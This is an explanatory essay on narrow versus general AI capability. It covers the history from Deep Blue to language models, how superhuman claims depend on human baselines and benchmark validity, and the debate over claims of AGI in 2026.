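# Narrow and General Capability: What It Shows When a Machine Outperforms People at a Task

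## Narrow and general capability: the background

Narrow capability is high performance at one task or a small family of tasks. General capability is success across a wide range of tasks, including ones for which nobody built or trained the system. A pocket calculator is an extreme example of narrow capability, since it does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person but does nothing else. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion but can only play chess. A typical adult would lose to both machines, but can cook, follow an argument, calm a frightened child, find the way across a strange city and learn a new card game in an evening, mostly at a middling standard. Researchers and philosophers have long disagreed about what it shows when a machine outperforms people at a task, and the disagreement has sharpened now that some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do well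 at many different tasks.

A task is a specified piece of work with a way of telling success from failure, such as multiplying two numbers or winning a game of chess. An ability is a more lasting capacity that explains success on many tasks. People can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from scores, and the inference can be wrong. "Superhuman" performance means doing better than a stated group of people at a stated task under stated conditions. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but that doesn't show it can do anything else. Generality is the range of tasks at which a system succeeds, which is separate from how well it performs them. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

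### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in New York in 1997, is the usual example of a narrow system. Its basic design goes back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Aske Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes the design's two parts. A search function runs through the possible moves, the possible replies, and so on. An evaluation function then scores how good the position at the end of each line looks for the program. The program works backwards from these scores. At the opponent's turns it takes the lowest value, since a good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and at its own turns it takes the highest. It then plays the move with the best resulting value. This procedure is called minimax, and it works better on faster computers. Jonathan Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Deep Blue's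 rate at 200 million positions a second and the human player's at two.

None of this machinery was useful outside chess. The evaluation function, which engineers had written for chess positions, was meaningless for anything else. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even with the board in plain view of its camera, and that the best chess program could not navigate to city hall.

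The same approach did not work well for Go. A player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo Tree Search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying every one and focuses on moves that have turned out well so far. Programs improved a great deal but then stalled at the level of a strong amateur. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, got past that level by adding neural networks to the search. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps until the outputs improve, and the result is an AI model. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

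AlphaGo's networks suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning from a given position. They first learned from records of games between strong human players, then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and has its parameters adjusted to make rewarded actions more likely. AlphaGo played against itself and was rewarded for winning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one in Seoul. According to Plaat, experts in computer games had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

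*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a successor from DeepMind, AlphaZero, that learned without human games. Starting from random play and knowing only the rules, it reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, and defeated a world-champion program in each. Whether AlphaZero was narrow depends on whether the name refers to the learning method or to the networks it trained. The method was the same for all three games, so it was fairly general, at least among board games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that had learned chess could not play Go. It is easy to assume that because a method is general, the machine it produces is too.

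### How a language model differs

A language model is also a neural network, and its developers also begin by training it on a single task, which is to predict each next word in a very large collection of text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). The model gives a probability to every candidate. If it gave the actual next word probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

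Predicting the next word is nominally as specific a task as winning at Go, but the data are much broader. People write about nearly everything, and a model that predicts their writing well has to capture much of what they write about. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that next-word prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

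The two kinds of program also differ in what people can ask them to do. A chess program takes a position and returns a move. A language model takes any text, so users can ask in ordinary words for a translation, a summary of a contract or a correction to computer code. They can also ask it to do things the developers never considered.

Prediction is now only the first stage. Developers follow it with post-training, which trains the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this is again reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. Developers also let models use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025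 to these two techniques and less to model size. This matters for judging generality because rewarding a model for solving mathematics problems may produce a better reasoner or only a better solver of those problems, and the mathematics score rises either way.

The survey's term is "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of serving one function or domain. This broad category includes chatbots and image generators, but also programs that predict the structures of biological molecules, on the grounds that people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Another common term is "agent", for a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent is usually a model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, issues a command, such as to open a file or search the web, receives the result as new input, and carries on until it finishes or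 gets stuck.

Researchers compare all these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, and sometimes with a human baseline, the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test. The test conditions can matter as much as the items. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the system has to work out without instructions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores on it for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. These results leave open which score is the model's own. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools. They concede that this has an awkward consequence,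 and compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Where the terms come from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that fully automated weapons production could set off an arms race that no one could stabilise. He used the phrase for AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such systems would not need to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace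 one. Burnell and colleagues leave out the words "industrial or military" when they quote this definition, which makes it sound more like a theory of intelligence than it was.

The term that caught on was suggested as a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial to keep. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, though Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard of it only some years later.

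Goertzel had two objections to the existing term "strong AI". The first was that its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for Deep Blue. The second was that the philosopher John Searle had given the term another meaning, the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the general factor that psychologists derive from intelligence test results. But Goertzel was uneasy about that word too, because no real system will ever be totally general. Some systems can be more general than others, but each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

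The book's definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems in many settings, and the ability to learn to handle problems that were unknown to the system when its makers built it. Goertzel and Pennachin put more weight on breadth and learning than Gubrud, whose main concern was whether a machine could stand in for a person at work. Each of these emphases appears in later definitions.

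The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term "narrow AI", which he used in 2005 for AI that "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence" and does so at human level or better. On this usage, a system can outperform people and still be narrow, because narrowness depends on how few functions it has. Kurzweil expected AI to become gradually less narrow as engineers combined methods and widened the range of each application. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that bats already beat people at interpreting sonar, calculators at arithmetic and chess programs at chess. He thought more profound issues would arise only with machines that had enough general intelligence "to substitute for humans across the board", a standard close to Gubrud's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote both writers as examples of a view they reject, that every system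 has a place on one scale running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence.

### The position in December 2026

By December 2026 the same models write software, prove theorems, operate computers and hold conversations, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. In the same month OpenAI put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and researchers then used Astra to formalise and verify it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*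 (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh offered to eat a hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had made a similar point in February, describing the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they could give expert-level answers in science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

This dispute is partly about evidence and partly about the meaning of a word, and both are often mixed up with a further question about human aims. The question about evidence is what a win shows. Deep Blue's victory showed that fast search and a good evaluation function were enough to beat the best human chess player, which is less than many people had expected such a victory to show. Similarly, a high benchmark score may reflect an ability that will carry over to other work, or something peculiar to the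 test.

More test results will not settle what "general" means. Two people can agree on every score Astra has received and still disagree about whether it is general, because one is thinking of the range of things it can do now and the other of its capacity to learn things it cannot yet do. Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who declared that "AGI has arrived", gave no definition or test that would let anyone check their claims.

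Once a machine surpasses people at a skill, they may drop it, keep it for pleasure, or change what they aim to achieve with it. Even a narrow machine can force that choice. Calculating was once a paid occupation, and the machines that ended it could do little besides calculate. AlphaGo was also narrow, but Go players kept playing, and Plaat describes professionals studying its games for its unusual moves.

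## What beating people at a task shows

Chess is an unusually clear case of superhuman performance. The best programs beat every living player, in fast games and slow ones, on cheap hardware, so the claim hardly depends on which people or conditions are meant. Most claims that a system is "superhuman at X" are less robust because they omit several details, and changing just one of these can reverse the verdict. The people could be average adults, experts or a committee that pools its answers. X could be a broad skill or one particular set of questions. Each side may have had one attempt or a hundred, and different amounts of time, money and equipment. The claim may be about average results or the worst ones.

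### How the verdict depends on the comparison

OpenAI's o3 model is an early example, from December 2024. ARC Prize, which runs a series of visual puzzle benchmarks, tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% for a run within the leaderboard's budget and 87.5% for a far more expensive one. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, averaged about 64% on a different set of puzzles from the same benchmark. By that standard, o3 was superhuman in both runs.

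o3 was not superhuman by the standard of the two people who had tried the benchmark's private puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). o3 also cost more than people did. ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle, and the cheaper o3 run cost $27 a puzzle. The other run used 172 times as much computing power, according to a statement by ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. If the cost rose in proportion, that run cost about $4,600 a puzzle. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 93% of ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 a puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid people.

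The claim also has to specify the system. OpenAI had trained the preview of o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the version it later released did much worse. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the released version scored 41% and 53% at two settings, both below the average for Mechanical Turk workers.

Comparing a machine with a group of people requires some care. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC benchmark, against 60% for the average human tester. Together, people solved 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but that isn't any one person's score. The organisers gave each puzzle to between two and ten people and selected only puzzles that at least two of them had solved, so the 100% is a result of that selection.

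Extra attempts raise scores too. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula that *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses. A model that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Whether the higher score should count depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with good tests can run ten attempts and keep the one that passes, but a patient who receives ten different diagnoses is no better off. An average score also can't show whether a system always solves some problems and never solves others, or solves all of them some of the time.

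A more recent experiment varied only the conditions for the people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks, to 20 AI models and a total of 153 people. In one condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for an eye movement, and then read the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Human accuracy was 66.9% in the first condition and 81.0% in the second. Thirteen models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people who could take their time.

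Kang and colleagues recommend the slower condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test, but they don't regard it as the limit of human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, their participants scored 60.6% at best. The published human score is 98.95%, though that test used the full set of questions and more answer options. Kang's participants may have been unable to make out some of the details on a fixed-size screen without zooming in.

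The choice of people to compare a machine with can matter as much as the conditions. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a 2023 study in which raters compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with answers that doctors had posted on Reddit. They rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, and 22% of the doctors'. ChatGPT wrote better replies than doctors posting on a forum, but this doesn't show that it would do better than a doctor seeing a patient in person.

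*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing and interpreting experiments, has a much more demanding baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of these experts attempted each task, with the same limits on computing power and time and the same AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that beats it has outperformed the best of a small group of well-prepared specialists, although they were not allowed to use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results.

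Readers can't judge such comparisons unless benchmark makers describe them, which they often don't. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may still have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell from the papers.

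*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, lists what developers should disclose, including how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable gaps, especially in example questions and in details of how the developers got the best performance from the models.

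### From a score to an ability

In 2024 the journal *Nature* reported in a headline that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell titled her reply *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* *Nature*'s evidence was a set of scores on benchmarks named after the abilities their makers hoped to measure, such as "Reading Comprehension" and "Visual Commonsense Reasoning". Mitchell objected that a system can outdo people on such a benchmark without outdoing them at the ability it is named after.

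The headline conflated a score, a task and an ability. The score is the share of a particular set of questions that a system got right. The task is answering questions about short passages. The ability is reading comprehension, which would also help with following a contract or noticing that a narrator is lying. It takes evidence to infer from the score that the system can do the task well, and further evidence to infer that it has the ability.

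Psychologists call the strength of this evidence construct validity. They developed the idea for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that its makers designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

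A GSM8K score shows how well a model solves grade-school math word problems in general only if the questions are a fair sample and the model was not trained on the answers. When other researchers tested models on new questions of the same kind, performance dropped significantly, which suggests that some models had been trained on the originals. Even if no answers leak, the questions can be unrepresentative. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

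It is harder to infer reasoning ability from scores on word problems, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic, and a wrong answer might come from a failure in any of the three. Scores would help show that the test measures reasoning if they correlated with scores on other reasoning tests but not with scores on tests of something else, and if they predicted how well a model reasons outside tests. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning in general need more support.

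The answer key may also be wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, moral permissibility and social support. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On the social-support questions the figure was 45%, where guessing would have given 50%. Participants rated one remark officially labelled "unsupportive" at an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Ying and colleagues picked these benchmarks because the questions are subjective, so people would probably disagree less about mathematics. Still, a model that scored 90% on the social-support questions would beat people mainly by agreeing with whoever wrote the answers.

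A perfect score on such a test is a poor stand-in for human performance. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. The comparison with the Reddit doctors had the opposite problem, since its human standard was probably too low.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark papers justify their claims. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts read. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 32.4% compared results with a human baseline. Statistical tests or estimates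 of uncertainty, which help show whether a small lead over people is luck, appeared in 16.0%. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate, because the two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers agreed moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. But the conferences' requirements are unlikely to have fixed the problem. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared 22 known concerns about evaluation with the checklists that authors complete for ACL and NeurIPS, two major AI conferences, and found 14 that neither checklist covered with a targeted question.

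### Performance and competence

A system can succeed at a task without having the ability the task is meant to test. Mitchell mentions a program that identified malignant skin cancers from photographs, partly by checking whether the picture included a ruler. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Another system did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another because certain keywords were associated with the right answers. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A system that relies on shortcuts can score very well but do worse when the photographs or the wording change.

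The opposite mistake is to take a failure as proof that the ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They do expect things to fall, and perhaps drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

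Firestone thinks some odd failures by machines have a similar explanation. Image-recognition programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone restricted people to the same choices, people picked the program's label more often than chance would predict, so the errors don't prove that the programs see nothing the way people do. Researchers can also restrict the machine, for example by passing its images through a model of the human retina, or give each side materials that suit it.

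A fair test sometimes confirms a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, and that failure is better evidence of a real limit than a chimpanzee's inability to speak. Firestone drew a similar conclusion about image-recognition networks of the time, which could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching but did little better than chance at judging whether they were the same.

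It isn't always clear whether a change to a test removes an obstacle or provides help. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 may have let the model show an ability it already had, or it may have supplied part of that ability.

### When a model "can" do something

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) argues that one success is weak evidence of an ability. It recommends a battery of tasks that measures how consistently a system succeeds, how well it copes with disruption and whether it can handle new conditions. Its account of ability draws on a definition by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, who say that a model has a capability if, under some set of suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries".

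In this sense, a model tries to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output, so trying does not require a mind. A tester can check whether a model is trying by changing the question. If the question is 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Suppose a user instructs a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it stays the same when the numbers change, so the model was not trying to add and the success does not count.

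The definition covers both kinds of mistake. The skin-cancer program gets no credit for a diagnosis that changes when someone crops out the ruler. A model that fails with one form of instructions but succeeds reliably with another has the capability, because the definition requires success only under some suitable set of conditions. A fair comparison between two models may therefore require different instructions for each.

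A model that never tries is a harder case. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for hate speech. The capability usually survives this training, and an unusual prompt or a little further training can bring it out again. But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and under the definition it would then have an ability it could never use.

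Harding and Sharadin recognise this problem, which also arises for human abilities, and suggest a fix. They require that some action that would count as doing the task be practically available to the model, and they would measure availability by the probability the model assigns to such outputs. A model that assigns them zero probability lacks the ability. This seems right for the perfect refuser, but it makes the difference between a model that can't do something and one that hardly ever will a matter of degree.

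Testers therefore need to report both how often a model tries and how often its attempts succeed. A model that makes a real attempt at only 20 out of 1,000 questions, and gets all 20 right, has a 100% success rate on its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against inferring an ability from such a narrow range.

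## The argument from one hard task to general intelligence

People who play grandmaster chess or prove difficult theorems can also do a great many other things, so it is natural to expect the same of a machine that does either. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. In people, doing X requires general intelligence.
2. This machine does X.
3. So this machine has general intelligence.

"General intelligence" here means whatever lets a person succeed across a wide range of tasks. The conclusion doesn't follow even when both premises are true, because the first premise is about people and the conclusion is about a machine. For it to follow, the first premise would have to say that *anything* that does X must have general intelligence. Studying people can't establish that, because it only shows which abilities go together in people. A clerk who adds up a column of figures uses attention, memory and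 some grasp of what numbers are, but a calculator gets the same total without any of them.

IQ tests have the same problem. Language models can score above the human average on them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. At best, skill at the puzzles correlates with wider abilities in people, and that correlation may not hold for machines.

A more careful version of the argument treats success at X as evidence instead of proof. Success multiplies the odds that the machine is general by P(success if general) / P(success if narrow). Suppose, for example, that a general machine would succeed with probability 0.9. Success then multiplies the odds by 90 if a narrow machine would succeed with probability 0.01, but by only 1.5 if a narrow machine would succeed with probability 0.6. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether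 X can be done without general intelligence, and people often cannot picture how it could be until somebody builds a machine that does it.

### Chess and Go

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. A year later Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw published a paper on chess programs, including their own, that explained why such a champion would matter. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They acknowledged that there might be a device that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, very effective but quite different in how it works, though they saw no sign of one. Such a device might play excellent chess without teaching anyone much about human thinking.

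In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. Asked for a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that he remembered the passage while thinking about Deep Blue, and recalled finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979.

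Hofstadter had based a forecast on the strong form of the first premise: a program that could beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue refuted it by beating the world champion, though it could do nothing but play chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered that a machine might play well by a method unlike human thought, as a wheel does the work of a leg, but they had not been able to identify one. Fast search turned out to be such a method.

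The premise may still be true of people. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), notes for a session at a major AI conference, cites psychological studies in which human players reasoned quite differently from the chess programs of the time, using methods that people also apply to many other problems. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that chess programs reach grandmaster level with limited intellectual mechanisms, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*).

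That substitution worked because relatively few moves at each turn in chess are worth following up, so a program can search deeply. The same approach had failed at Go, so Go seemed a more promising test of general intelligence. AlphaGo's learned judgement of moves and positions is closer to what people call intuition than anything in Deep Blue, and it is reasonable to consider AlphaGo the more impressive AI. But AlphaGo was just as narrow, since a program could also play Go well without general intelligence, using a different method from the one that worked for chess.

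### First steps

Someone who accepts that Deep Blue was narrow may still see it as a stage on the way to a general machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", borrowing the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's description of it as the claim that the field has been inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

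Mitchell lists this argument first among four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions about AI, and describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People who see a machine do something amazing in one area often assume that the field is that much closer to general AI. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks the continuum leaves out common sense, the everyday background knowledge that people use without noticing.

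The monkey comparison suits Deep Blue well, because no amount of extra search speed would have produced a chess program that could summarise a contract. It is less apt for GPT-3. OpenAI's later language models write software and operate computers, and although the company changed a good deal about how it trains them, GPT-3 now looks like a real step towards greater breadth. This is consistent with Mitchell's argument, which shows that an impressive feat is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because they differ in whether the method behind the feat works on other kinds of task.

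AlphaZero's method generalized, at least across three board games. In chess, it searched much more selectively than Stockfish, the champion program it beat, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, extended the method. AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out which position each move would lead to. MuZero instead learned to predict the information its search needed, such as the likely reward and the most promising next moves. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at the three board games and set a new standard on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

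However, DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network for each of the 60 games, as it had for each of AlphaZero's games, so no single network could play them all. A person who learns Go after chess, by contrast, can still play chess.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) observes that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change in its context or task. By this measure, there was real progress from Deep Blue to MuZero. To move from chess to Go, Deep Blue's engineers would have needed to write most of a new program. AlphaZero's engineers had to supply the new rules and start a new training run. MuZero's engineers could leave the network to learn most of the rules. Engineers had less to do each time, so the method had become more general, though the networks had not. The argument from X to general intelligence looks stronger than it is when "the machine"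 refers to the method in the second premise and to a trained network in the conclusion.

### Why people pick the wrong tasks

Chess and mathematics became tests of intelligence because people find them hard. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, points out that people call walking and understanding speech easy because these come naturally to nearly everyone. They call Go and the violin hard because only some people can master them, with talent and a lot of effort. These labels reflect how a skill varies among people and can be a poor guide to what a machine would need to perform the skill.

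The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and the reverse, which is now called Moravec's paradox. It was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had shaped the sensory and motor parts of the brain for survival over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and small addition. People are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how much these involve. Reasoning feels harder because people do it consciously and are not especially good at it.

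Moravec's explanation is plausible but hard to test. Chess is much younger than walking, but it also has exact rules and a clear result, either of which could explain why programmers found it easier. In 2021 Mitchell still listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and within a few years language models were good at it. This fits Moravec's explanation, because language is more recent than walking, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers had an enormous amount of text to train on and nothing comparable for walking.

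In 1998 Moravec described human competence as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. In the passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, which the water had already covered. The peaks are locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social interaction, which Moravec expected to be flooded within another half century. Chess and theorem proving are both in the foothills, so on this picture a machine that proves theorems has reached no higher a level than one that plays chess.

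### When critics change the test

Defenders of the argument fairly complain that critics say a task takes real intelligence, then decide it never did once a machine can do it. This pattern is known as the AI effect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count shifting standards among the problems with using "human-level intelligence" as a benchmark, and they repeat a remark attributed to McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." If critics can always withdraw the test afterwards, no result could count as evidence of intelligence.

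Withdrawing a test is sometimes the right response, though, as it was with chess. A machine that beat everyone at chess and could do nothing else is a counterexample to the claim that chess takes general intelligence. People who gave up that claim in 1997 were learning from the result. They gave it up because Deep Blue was narrow, which anyone could check, and not merely because a machine had won.

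The same reasoning would not justify dropping a test after a win by a machine that could also do many other things. A critic who replaces the test anyway is evading the result unless they have some other reason, such as evidence that the machine had seen the answers. Critics can guard against this by saying beforehand which result would change their minds, as Hofstadter in effect did. His forecast was specific enough for Deep Blue's win to prove it wrong.

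Hofstadter's later view of Deep Blue is consistent with what he had always wanted from AI, though it might seem evasive. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in an interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He objects that the program reveals nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. Hofstadter had wanted AI to explain the mind, and had distanced himself from the field early on because so much of it did not try to. Deep Blue should have changed his opinion of what chess requires, but he could revise that opinion without changing what he wanted from AI.

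Defenders of AI can also misuse the AI effect. Critics dismissed earlier results too quickly, but that does not make the next result evidence of general intelligence. One still has to ask how likely a narrow machine was to achieve it. Critics who infer from one silly mistake that a system lacks general intelligence should likewise ask how likely a general system was to make that mistake.

### The mathematics of 2026

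In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million. If any single achievement is good evidence of general intelligence, these two are strong candidates.

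The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the proof was produced. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, its researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and communicate within their own group.

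A group of nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each, and passed these on. During the run, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it.

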